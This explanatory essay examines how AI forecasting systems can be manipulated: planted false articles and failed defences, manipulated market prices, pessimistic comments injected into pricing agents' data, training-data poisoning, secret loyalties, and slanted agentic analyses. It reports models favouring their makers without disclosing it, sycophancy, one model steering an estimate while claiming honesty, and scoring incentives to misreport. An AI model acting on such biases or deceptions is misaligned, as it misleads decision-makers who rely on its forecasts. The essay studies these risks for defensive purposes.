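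Lu and Zhang tested three defences on the standard forecaster. Each worked against a simple attack but failed against one tailored to that defence.

A list of 2,000 approved publishers blocked all false articles from unknown sites without reducing accuracy. But the system identified each article's publisher by a label, and when the false articles carried an approved publisher's name, the attack was as strong as before. Publishers could make these labels much harder to forge by cryptographically signing their work. But a genuine publisher can still repeat a false story, as several news organisations did with the fake election polls of August 2026.

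The second defence made a separate forecast from each document, plus one from no documents, and took the median. Suppose seven forecasts of a flood are 20%, 22%, 25%, 27%, 28%, 30% and 33%, with a median of 27%. If a false article changes the 20% to 85%, the median rises by only one point, to 28%. If false articles change four of the seven to 85%, the median is 85%. In the tests, a single false article had little effect beyond chance, but five still moved 52% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% mark, because they usually made up most of the evidence. The method also made forecasts from genuine news more accurate, so it seems worth using even if nobody is attacking.

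The third defence screened for machine-written text, which is often unusually predictable to another language model. At first it removed every false article, along with 5% of the genuine ones. After Lu and Zhang made the writing less predictable, most of the false articles got through and the attack regained most of its effect.

### Do larger models resist?

The models in these tests were small even by the standards of 2024, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The systems that rival superforecasters use far more capable models, which might detect that a report contradicts everything else they have read, or search for confirmation before changing their forecasts.

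*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tests five of the most capable AI models available and large forecasting systems already in use. It finds that one false article can still change a forecast, and that this depends mainly on whether the search finds the article. The large systems found it in about 90% of runs. They search more thoroughly than a simple forecaster, which makes them more likely to find a false report along with the genuine ones.

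Asking the model to identify fabrications doesn't solve the problem. The model flagged the false article, but also nearly half of the genuine news. If a search returned one false article and nine genuine ones, the model would flag about five, four of them genuine. Discarding everything it flagged would stop the attack but also remove almost half of the genuine evidence.

A combination of defences resisted the known workarounds when the attacker used four articles, but failed against 16 altered copies. It also needed 48 calls to a language model where a single forecaster needs one, discarded two fifths of the genuine news it found, and declined to answer more often. Declining to answer can favour one side. If the ministry builds the barrier only when a forecast exceeds 30%, the railway's backers win whenever the system gives no forecast.

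In both studies, the researchers put the false articles straight into the archive. A real attacker would first have to publish a page that search engines index and rank highly, which may be the hardest part. The 90% figure measures how often the systems found an article already in their archive, so it may overstate the chance of success for a new page on an unknown website.

### Market prices as evidence

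A manipulator can also reach an AI forecaster through a prediction market. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting sites, and for those the test shows each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts to find out how much that price helps.

The institute had run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, the models typically scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With it, they typically scored 68.1, and a typical run improved by about 16 points. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

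Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were both significantly more accurate. Those two deserve more attention than other near misses because people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

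*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the test. Alur and colleagues are more positive about Bridgewater's system. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than prices in busy markets, but combining the two gave better results than the prices alone, so at least one system had information that the prices lacked.

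It is harder to tell whether particular systems copy the market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In Dominus's data, 67% of one anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But about half of the market questions had prices below 5% or above 95%, and two forecasters who both think an event is almost impossible will give nearly the same answer without copying each other. The system's developers also haven't disclosed what information it received.

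The evidence is stronger for the baseline models, because their forecasts clearly changed when they saw the price. A system's explanation can also reveal its sources. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market at predicting US interest rate decisions. Before the Federal Reserve's April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on trackers based on market prices.

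Someone who manipulates a market price can probably also move the forecast of an AI that relies on it. Suppose the AI gives equal weight to its own research and the market, and both put the chance of a flood at 27%. Pushing the market to 35% would raise the forecast to 31%. An official who reads the forecast might take it as independent confirmation of the market price, even though it was partly based on that price. Dominus did not test forecasters on manipulated prices, so the size of this effect is unknown.

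Good timing could make the attack cheap. Traders often correct a false price eventually, but a system that reads the price only once, before the correction, will keep the error. The manipulator then has to hold the price only at the moment of that reading, as with the five-minute bets on Bitcoin before Polymarket began averaging prices. In many small congressional markets in 2026, a $100 bet could move the price by five cents.

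AI forecasters might also make markets worse at correcting manipulated prices. A market full of AI traders that rely on the current price would resemble the case in Rasooly and Rozzi's model where a manipulated price never recovers. AI traders that did independent research could instead correct errors faster than people do. A ministry would therefore benefit from asking for two forecasts, one made with the market price and one made without it.

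### Changing how the facts appear

An outsider may be able to influence an AI system without inventing an event. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) studied AI agents that set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents didn't state probabilities, but to set prices they had to judge how customers and rivals would behave.

Lee and Park changed one firm's market information by showing a rival's price in a different format (such as "147 cents" instead of "1.47"), listing the firms in a different order, or adding a general comment about the market. The simulation had fixed demand and the agents knew all the relevant numbers, so a comment that demand was weakening should have had no effect.

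The pessimistic comment caused the largest changes. Lee and Park measured profits on a scale where 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is the level firms could reach by acting as a monopoly. In a market with two firms that both used the model Gemma-9B, the comment reduced average profits from −0.15 to −3.84. Neutral sentences in the same place generally had much smaller effects, which suggests that the pessimistic content mattered and not just the extra text. Changes to the format sometimes raised profits.

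Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen family, the effect nearly doubled between the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, then fell at 72 billion to about half what it was at 7 billion. The largest Llama model was less affected than the smallest, but still considerably affected. The largest model in each family seems more resistant, but not enough to rely on.

Fact-checking would not catch a change from dollars to cents, because both versions are true. Removing the added comments before the agent read them eliminated their effect, but in a real market this could also remove useful news. Limiting how far the agent could change its prices helped only partly. The simulations show what someone who controls a firm's data feed could do, but they are not evidence that any company has done it.

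### Propaganda and training data

Some propaganda may already be aimed at AI systems. A network of websites known as Pravda republishes millions of pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages. Because the sites attract so few human visitors, researchers at the American Sunlight Project suggested in 2025 that they were intended mainly for the software that collects text for AI models.

Tests of chatbots have given very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. A study published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network's sites in 8%.

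NewsGuard had chosen stories that the network was promoting, so its questions were more likely to lead a chatbot to the network's articles. In the Harvard journal's study, chatbots seemed to cite these sites mainly when reliable sources had written little on the subject. Both findings could be right, since a propagandist may do best with obscure claims that nobody else has discussed. Neither team asked for probabilities, so their tests don't show how far such stories would move a forecast.

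Outsiders could also try to influence a model by planting documents in its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever it saw a certain phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more text.

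This is worrying because an attacker may not need to control any particular share of the data. But making a model produce nonsense in response to a rare phrase is much easier than raising its estimate for one river by four points while leaving everything else normal. The attacker would also have to act months before the forecast and hope that the developer collects the documents and doesn't remove them. For the contractor, a false article that the system finds by searching is quicker and easier to aim.

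### What an attack costs

A language model can write a false news article for less than a cent. In a market that uses Hanson's rule with a liquidity parameter of €10,000, raising the flood price from 27% to 40% would cost a manipulator about €370 on average. One article produced the same 13-point rise in Lu and Zhang's test. The attacker would also have to get the article into search results, which would add to the cost, but neither study measured how much.

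The bigger difference is that traders who spot a false price can take the manipulator's €370, so they have a reason to look for one. Nobody earns anything by finding a false article that only an AI forecaster has read. A newspaper or a rival contractor might expose it, but they may never know that it affected a decision.

Manipulation of AI forecasts may cluster less tightly around cutoffs than the earlier cost argument predicts. If one article can add 13 points to a forecast rather than four, a manipulator could target any river with a forecast above 17%, not just those above 26%. But large changes are more likely to attract attention, so a careful manipulator would still prefer a river near the cutoff.

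The prediction about thin conditions has better support. In Lu and Zhang's test, the forecast moved by an average of 39 points when false articles made up at least three quarters of the documents the system kept. A false article about a presidential election competes with thousands of genuine reports, but one about a flood barrier in a small town may compete with only five. The attack was also weaker on questions from Metaculus, which tend to have longer horizons and more detailed rules about what counts as a yes.

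Manipulators are also likely to choose the easiest point of attack, and Lu and Zhang easily moved to a new one each time they blocked the old one. But they were researchers testing their own systems. There is no comparable evidence about what people with real stakes have done to AI forecasts, or about whether attempts increase as more people rely on the forecasts. A ministry could help answer the second question by announcing the date on which it will start using an AI forecaster. Researchers could then count new articles before and after that date, and compare rivers just below the cutoff with rivers that have no chance of getting a barrier.

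## Can suppliers, customers or governments bend an AI forecast from inside?

A false article changes an AI forecast only if the system finds it and treats it as credible. The company that runs the system can change the forecast without publishing anything, and so can a customer, by choosing how to ask the question. A government can pressure the company. There is little public evidence that anyone has manipulated an important forecast in these ways, but experiments suggest that such attempts would often change the answers of the models behind these systems.

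### Suppliers with money on the outcome

Some companies both sell forecasts and bet on them. The founders who boasted in Astral Codex Ten of large trading profits run FutureSearch, which sells forecasts to anyone with an account, and Preseen, which was testing its product with a limited group of customers in July 2026. They resemble the banks that set LIBOR more than a rating agency, which rarely bets on its own grades.

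Trading gives a supplier a good reason to be accurate, but also a position to protect. Suppose it has bought 500,000 contracts at 27 cents each, and each pays €1 if the town floods. If it tells customers that the chance is 31% and their buying raises the price to 31 cents, its contracts gain €20,000. It can sell them long before anyone knows whether the town will flood. There is no evidence that either company has done this.

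American brokers' analysts have to disclose whether they own the shares they write about. Companies have started to write rules on prediction markets too, but these stop employees from profiting from their employer's secrets and don't make a seller of forecasts tell its customers which way it has bet. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that Seagate has barred staff from speculating on Seagate, and that Smith & Wesson has barred any position connected to the company.

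A sponsor could also pay for a favourable answer. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but left the choice to the model. More than half the time, 18 of the 23 recommended a sponsored flight that was nearly twice the price. Claude 4.5 Opus did so 28% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 83%.

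Customers may also accept biased advice from an AI. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, people picked a sponsored book nearly three times as often.

OpenAI has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. It says that it labels them clearly and that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The flight experiment doesn't contradict this, because the researchers put the sponsorship into the model's instructions themselves. But it shows that one sentence in the instructions, which customers never see, could be enough for a supplier to bend a forecast. Customers couldn't tell from a single forecast whether the sentence was there.

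### Models that favour their makers

Owners' interests have affected AI products in use, though the documented cases don't involve forecasts. In 2025 an xAI executive confirmed that someone had changed the instructions of Grok, the company's chatbot, to exclude sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. Later that year, users found that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before it answered questions on subjects such as Israel and Gaza.

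The best evidence on forecasts is an experiment by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Each prompt also said that the user was thinking of investing in a named AI company, which was one of six. The company's name should hardly affect the answer. Each model answered 1,000 times for every combination of company and wording.

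Three Claude models estimated a lower chance of a crash when the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than when it was in a competitor. The gaps were 2.3, 3.2 and 6.5 percentage points. Two GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was 1.2 points higher for Google than for a competitor.

Betley and colleagues ran a second test to check for an innocent explanation, that the models had answered about the named company and rated Anthropic as more likely than others to survive a crash. They gave the models a post that was sceptical about large language models and tagged one of the companies, then asked for the chance that any company would reach human-level AI with such models by 2035. Two of the three Claude models still gave clearly more favourable answers when the tag was Anthropic's. Their written reasoning mostly did not mention the influence.

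A model may also favour one outcome for reasons unrelated to its maker. In another of these experiments, the user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and promised to give money to a good cause if the answer was below 40 million and to a bad one if it was above. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows the estimate falling from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that the estimate was honest. Most of the models tested showed some bias of this kind.

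The ministry's flood decision has the same form, with different consequences above and below a 30% cutoff. If training has left a model with a preference for protecting towns over building railways, an official who explains what the forecast is for may get a higher flood probability, which would benefit the contractor even though it did nothing to influence the forecast.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 damaging news stories and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI answered more favourably about their own makers, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. The effect for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about xAI and wholly unfavourable ones about everyone else.

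OpenAI's models were therefore biased when they discussed the news but not when they forecast a crash. A buyer can't assume that a model that passes one such test will pass another. Neither study shows that any company intended the bias. It could come from deliberate training, or from favourable material about the company that happens to be in its model's training data.

### Secret loyalties

A supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, could also deliberately build in a hidden bias. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues (2026), describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular party's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused this intentionally, so on present evidence Claude's leaning towards Anthropic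 would not count.

Researchers have already trained simple versions of these loyalties into models that anyone can download, and audits that could examine only the models' answers failed to detect them. A loyalty may be active all the time or only after a chosen trigger, and the model may take one fixed action or choose its own.

In June 2026 *AI Integrity* judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme secretly on someone's behalf across many situations, but might soon acquire them. A model can bias forecasts without these abilities by following a simple rule, such as adding four percentage points whenever a question names a certain river. If one question in 200 names the river, the rule adds about 0.000008 to the system's expected Brier score, too little for any accuracy test to detect.

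### Agreeing with the customer

Customers can unintentionally influence a forecast by saying what they think. Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to agree with its user. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *CheatBench* with seven long-range questions, such as whether regulators will approve, by 2040, a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease. They asked each question 100 times on its own, 100 times after a user claiming to work in the field expressed optimism, and 100 times after such a user expressed doubt.

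Two Claude models and a Gemini model moved their forecasts, on average, 1% to 7% of the way to 100% for an optimist and 22% to 34% of the way to 0% for a sceptic. A DeepSeek model moved about half the way in either direction. If these averages held for the flood forecast of 27%, the Claude and Gemini models would give a doubtful official between 18% and 21%, and a confident one between 28% and 32%. The DeepSeek model would give the doubtful official about 14% and the confident one more than 60%.

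Real shifts are probably smaller on most questions, because Phan and colleagues chose these seven after earlier tests showed that answers to them moved in both directions. Some movement is also reasonable. If a neuroscientist expects a treatment soon, a good forecaster would count that as evidence.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects by comparing how far a model's answer shifts when the user holds a belief with how far it shifts when an unnamed third person does. One of their tasks was to predict how a conversation would end. The answers shifted further when the belief was the user's, which the content of the opinion can't explain. However, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a user's belief conflicts with a source that looks reliable, models side with the source more often. Much of what looks like flattery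 may be too much trust in whatever the prompt contains. The result for the ministry is the same either way, because a minister's hopes are not evidence about the river.

Sycophantic advice doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of choices drawn from 30 tasks, including investment and stock-market forecasting. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. But people who had used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not, and did better on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

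The likely reason is that the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had less of this benefit, but still didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot. These results are reassuring about people who want to choose well. They are weaker evidence about an official who reads only the probability, and very little evidence about one who wants a particular number to show someone else.

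### Asking until the answer suits

A customer with a stake can ask several systems and report the forecast they like best, just as borrowers shop for ratings. Suppose five independent forecasts are normally distributed around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 52%, and a customer can report only that one. The average of all five would still be about 40%.

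When the average forecast is near a cutoff, much less scatter is enough to put some forecasts past it. If forecasts of the flood vary around 27% with a standard deviation of five points, each has a 27% chance of exceeding the ministry's 30% cutoff, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of five will. One system charged $8 per forecast, so the contractor could buy all five for $40.

Five systems that use similar models and read the same articles won't be independent. If half of the variance comes from shared errors, the highest of the five in the first example averages 48% instead of 52%. Good systems may also agree closely. FutureSearch and Preseen put the chance of halving the number of colds by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, so a shopper would gain little by choosing between them.

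A customer can reword a question to get more attempts at a favourable forecast. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that models' forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and framing of the question. Wording also affects the advice an official gets when asking how to act on a forecast. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), models gave different recommendations when the same probability was presented as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. They seldom reversed their advice, but often changed how much risk they recommended. The effect was about five times as large when the good outcome had a 20% chance as when it had an 80% chance. Putting every probability into one standard form helped more than telling the model to ignore the framing.

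The contractor could also order a study with a convenient conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents real data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent received a paragraph describing a belief on one side of the debate and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but was not asked for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

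Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach different conclusions from the same data, often opposite ones. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had studied the same question. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as each side looked for explanations of unwelcome results and accepted welcome ones. The final choice of what to report widened the gap. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration could not have an effect, the two sides still disagreed.

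Review didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and at least two of the three human experts on a panel approved 31 of the 40 reports they checked. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. In the earlier flood example, a slanted rainfall study cost the contractor €60,000, including an allowance for the risk of being caught. An honest-looking study from a tool like this would cost less and carry less risk.

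A similar experiment suggests that mild beliefs may matter less than this. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found only a modest difference between agents that had read that a hypothesis was plausible and agents that had read the reverse. But when they told agents to look for support, the share of analyses that backed the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than among the most sceptical agents, depending on the data. An AI auditor that could see the full record of each analysis rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to look for support, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Choosing a different model also changed the results, sometimes by a lot.

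These experiments show that shopping for an answer would work. The evidence that customers would do it comes from ratings and forecasts made by people. Borrowers bought the best of several ratings, and superiors sent transport forecasters' numbers back until they got ones they liked.

### Governments as buyers and regulators

The US government has become a large customer for AI. According to *AI Integrity*, more than 60% of federal employees use AI every day. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, contracts must let an agency charge the supplier the cost of removing a model that breaks the contract's terms.

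Neutrality rules could make advice more independent, because they give a buyer grounds to reject a model that promotes its owner's politics. But the buyer also decides what counts as neutral, so the rules could make advice less independent. Suppose a model forecasts that new tariffs will raise prices by more than the administration has promised. The order's first principle protects that forecast if it is honest, but a supplier can't be sure that officials will consider it honest rather than partisan.

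A dispute in early 2026 showed that an AI company that disagrees with this customer risks losing its federal business. Anthropic refused to lift restrictions that kept its models out of domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The news site Defense One reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic's products a "supply chain risk". Trump ordered every federal agency to phase them out, and Anthropic went to court.

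The quarrel was about how the government could use the models, not what they forecast, so it is not a case of manipulation. But any supplier can infer from it what might happen if it offends the government in other ways. Federal agencies acting together have even more power over a supplier than a few large banks had over the rating agencies.

The CIA concluded instead that it depended too much on its suppliers. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that it could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, and that it wanted to buy from several. That would make it easier to compare forecasts and notice when one supplier's differed from the rest. It would also make each supplier easier to replace, and so perhaps more eager to please.

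The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the executive branch has a strong incentive to look for AI models that favour their developer or a foreign power, and its security agencies have the skills to find them. But it has no such incentive to look for models that favour the executive branch itself.

Pressure on a supplier would also be harder to see than pressure on a statistician. Erika McEntarfer's dismissal from the Bureau of Labor Statistics made headlines within hours. If a company softened its model's instructions after a phone call, nobody would lose a job, and the only trace would be a slightly different forecast.

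### Could people go on trusting a bad forecaster?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, describes a risk of "trust lock-in" in *AI for AI for Epistemics*. It argues that people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early tool can build a lead that has little to do with its quality. Someone with an agenda might design a tool that only looks neutral. More probably, a mediocre product will arrive first, and its owner's commercial interests will bias its output in its own favour and against its rivals. If people then ask that tool which tools to trust, better ones may never catch up.

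There is some evidence for the last step. Betley and colleagues had AI agents pick the best of four answers to each of a set of questions. One model had written all the answers, but the file randomly labelled them as the work of different models. On mathematical proofs, an agent built on Claude chose the answer labelled as an older Claude model's 37% of the time and the one labelled as GPT-4o's 26% of the time. An agent built on GPT showed no such preference on the proofs, but favoured the GPT-4o label on another set of questions. A ministry that asks its AI adviser to compare AI advisers should at least remove the names of the models being compared.

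Credit ratings also show that a failure doesn't always end people's trust. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominate the ratings business even though so many AAA ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008, partly because laws and contracts already required their ratings.

Forethought worries less about forecasting than about tools for judging misinformation or doing philosophy, because a forecaster can build a public track record. It also doubts that holding back would help, since some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway.

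### What a public record can and can't catch

Buyers can test an AI forecaster in a way they never could test a rating agency, by putting thousands of questions to it and its rivals and waiting to see what happens. On 5,000 independent questions with probabilities near 27%, the gap between forecast and actual frequencies has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so buyers would soon detect a supplier that added four points to every forecast. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers could also test methods on past events whose outcomes aren't in the training data.

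A buyer can also look for bias before the outcomes are known. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposed that independent evaluators compare a model's answers to questions that differ only in whether they touch on its developer's commercial interests. Betley and colleagues' experiment did much the same and detected gaps of two or three points without waiting five years to see whether the bubble burst. Nobody could have tested Moody's this way, by asking it to rate the same bond 1,000 times under different clients' names. But the method finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for, and a supplier could give evaluators a less biased version of the model than it gives customers.

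Comparing forecasts with outcomes is least likely to reveal a bias that affects only a few questions. A supplier might be honest about everything except its own industry. With 20 questions on that industry, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so an exaggeration of four points could easily go undetected.

Rare events have a similar problem. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%, more than twice as high. Over 400 independent questions of this kind, a 1% rate would produce four events on average and a 2.2% rate about nine, which is barely enough to tell the two rates apart. The blog's author, who belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring the treaty about, didn't accept either number.

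Forecasts of distant events are proved right or wrong too late for anyone to be punished. By 2040 the system that forecast the number of colds will be many versions out of date, and its successors' records will be little guide to its accuracy. The same delay protected analysts who rated long-term debt generously. Forethought is generally hopeful about AI forecasting but makes an exception for very long-run forecasts, because it is unclear how to train or evaluate a system on them.

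When a system forecasts the outcome of each option, only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. Suppose it predicts €90 million of flood damage without a barrier and €10 million with one. If the ministry builds the barrier, nobody will find out whether the €90 million figure was right. A contractor who wanted to exaggerate the barrier's benefit would therefore do best to inflate that figure.

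Consistency checks can help when outcomes can't be used to judge a forecast. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices and works out what a trader could earn from contradictions between them. If a system gives a 31% chance that the river will flood and a 73% chance that it won't, a trader could sell a €1 contract on each outcome, collect €1.04 and pay out only €1. Large contradictions are a good reason to distrust a forecast, and a customer can find them in minutes. But a supplier that inflates the chance of a flood to 31% will still pass if it also lowers the chance of no flood to 69%.

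## Can a forecaster be rewarded for honesty when its forecast decides what happens?

Suppliers, customers and governments may distort a forecast for their own reasons. Even a forecaster that cares only about its accuracy score can have a reason to misreport if its forecast helps decide what happens.

The Brier score normally rewards honesty because of how it splits into two parts. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, its expected score is

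q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who can't affect the event controls only the second part, so does best by being honest. Other proper scoring rules split similarly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that an early paper on these rules, from 1956, explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event.

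A forecaster with influence can also reduce the first part by making the outcome more predictable. It can steer the user towards a predictable option or change the chance of the event itself.

### Steering the choice

Suppose option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance. The user picks the option with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, because nobody will find out how the other option would have turned out. An honest forecaster leads the user to A and expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A forecaster who reports 5% for A and tells the truth about B leads the user to B and expects a score of 0.09. The lie improves the forecaster's expected score but cuts the user's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

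Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They showed that no scoring rule can make complete honesty the forecaster's single best strategy if the user always picks an option by a fixed rule. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain this result in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

The same incentive could favour the contractor in the flood example even if the contractor did nothing. Suppose the ministry asks for the chance that homes in the town will flood, and the honest answers are 27% without a barrier and 2% with one. The ministry will build the barrier if the forecast without one exceeds 30%. If the forecaster answers honestly, the ministry doesn't build, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.20. If the forecaster says 31% instead of 27%, the ministry builds the barrier and scores only the 2% forecast, so the expected score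 is 0.02.

Traders in a decision market have a slightly different incentive from a lone forecaster, who prefers the most predictable option. Traders earn money by correcting prices, so they prefer the option whose price is furthest from the truth. In the earlier example of a manager hiring one of two developers, the trader steered the manager to the weaker candidate because only that candidate's price was wrong.

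### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues propose giving every option some chance of selection and dividing the forecaster's score by the chance of the option selected. They compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect a question that they know the assistant never marks. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students should prepare for all of them equally.

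In the example, the user could choose the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

| How the user chooses and scores | Expected score for honesty (A 60%, B 10%) | Expected score for understating A (A 5%, B 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast, with the ordinary Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Takes the higher forecast 90% of the time, and divides the score by the option's chance of selection | 0.33 | 0.63 |

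Under the second rule, the forecaster's expected total score is the same as if the user had tried both options and scored both forecasts. The forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice, and lying about either option worsens its expected score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the rule into contracts that people can trade. If the user picks an option that had a 10% chance of selection, each winning contract on it pays €10 instead of €1.

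The drawback is that the user must sometimes take an option that looks worse. Choosing B 10% of the time lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%. Choosing it 1% of the time lowers the chance only to 59.5%, but makes the scores vary wildly. If the user charges €1,000 per Brier point, an honest forecaster pays €330 on average. But if the user picks B and it succeeds, which happens once in 1,000 cases, the forecaster owes €81,000.

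The user also has to be willing to act on the draw. If the draw required a ministry to leave a dangerous river unprotected, the ministry would be tempted to draw again, and a forecaster who expected that would go back to steering the choice. But Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision market needs random choice to give traders a strict incentive to be honest about every option, and that the same is true with a single forecaster, except in rare cases.

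Their alternative is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay for good results. Suppose the user pays €1,000 for a success and charges €1,000 per Brier point. A forecaster who leads the user to A expects €600 − €240 = €360, while one who leads the user to B expects €100 − €90 = €10. The forecaster therefore wants the user to choose the better option and to know its true chance of success. The forecast for the rejected option remains unreliable, because the forecaster expects the same payment for any figure low enough to get it rejected. The method also works with only one expert at a time, and it gives that expert a stake in the result.

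*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes another way to avoid random choice. In its example, a company choosing between two product lines has some early evidence of its own about one of them. The company asks experts to forecast what this evidence shows, scores them against it, and then chooses whichever product looks better, so the choice can't affect anyone's score. But the company's evidence is now the settlement source, so the experts must not be able to see it or tamper with it.

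### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. The technical term is performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

Suppose that reporting p makes the event's probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once published, because it makes the probability exactly 50%. If the forecaster is scored by squared error, where lower is better, reporting 50% gives an expected score of 0.25. Reporting 0 makes the probability 10% and gives an expected score of 0.10. The expected score for any report p is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, so the only accurate forecast gets the worst expected score.

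*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts get the same expected Brier score, although the bank is fairly safe after the first and likely to suffer a run after the second. The forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to about 95%.

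Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases of this kind where the forecast with the best expected score is not self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

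They also show that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as the user likes. Under one such rule, an honest forecaster who believes the chance is q expects a reward proportional to e^(80q). In the 0.1 + 0.8p example, the forecaster would then report 55% when the true chance was 54%, an error of one point. But such rules are hard to use in practice. Under this one, the same small misreport would reduce the forecaster's expected reward by about nine million times as much at 60% as at 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

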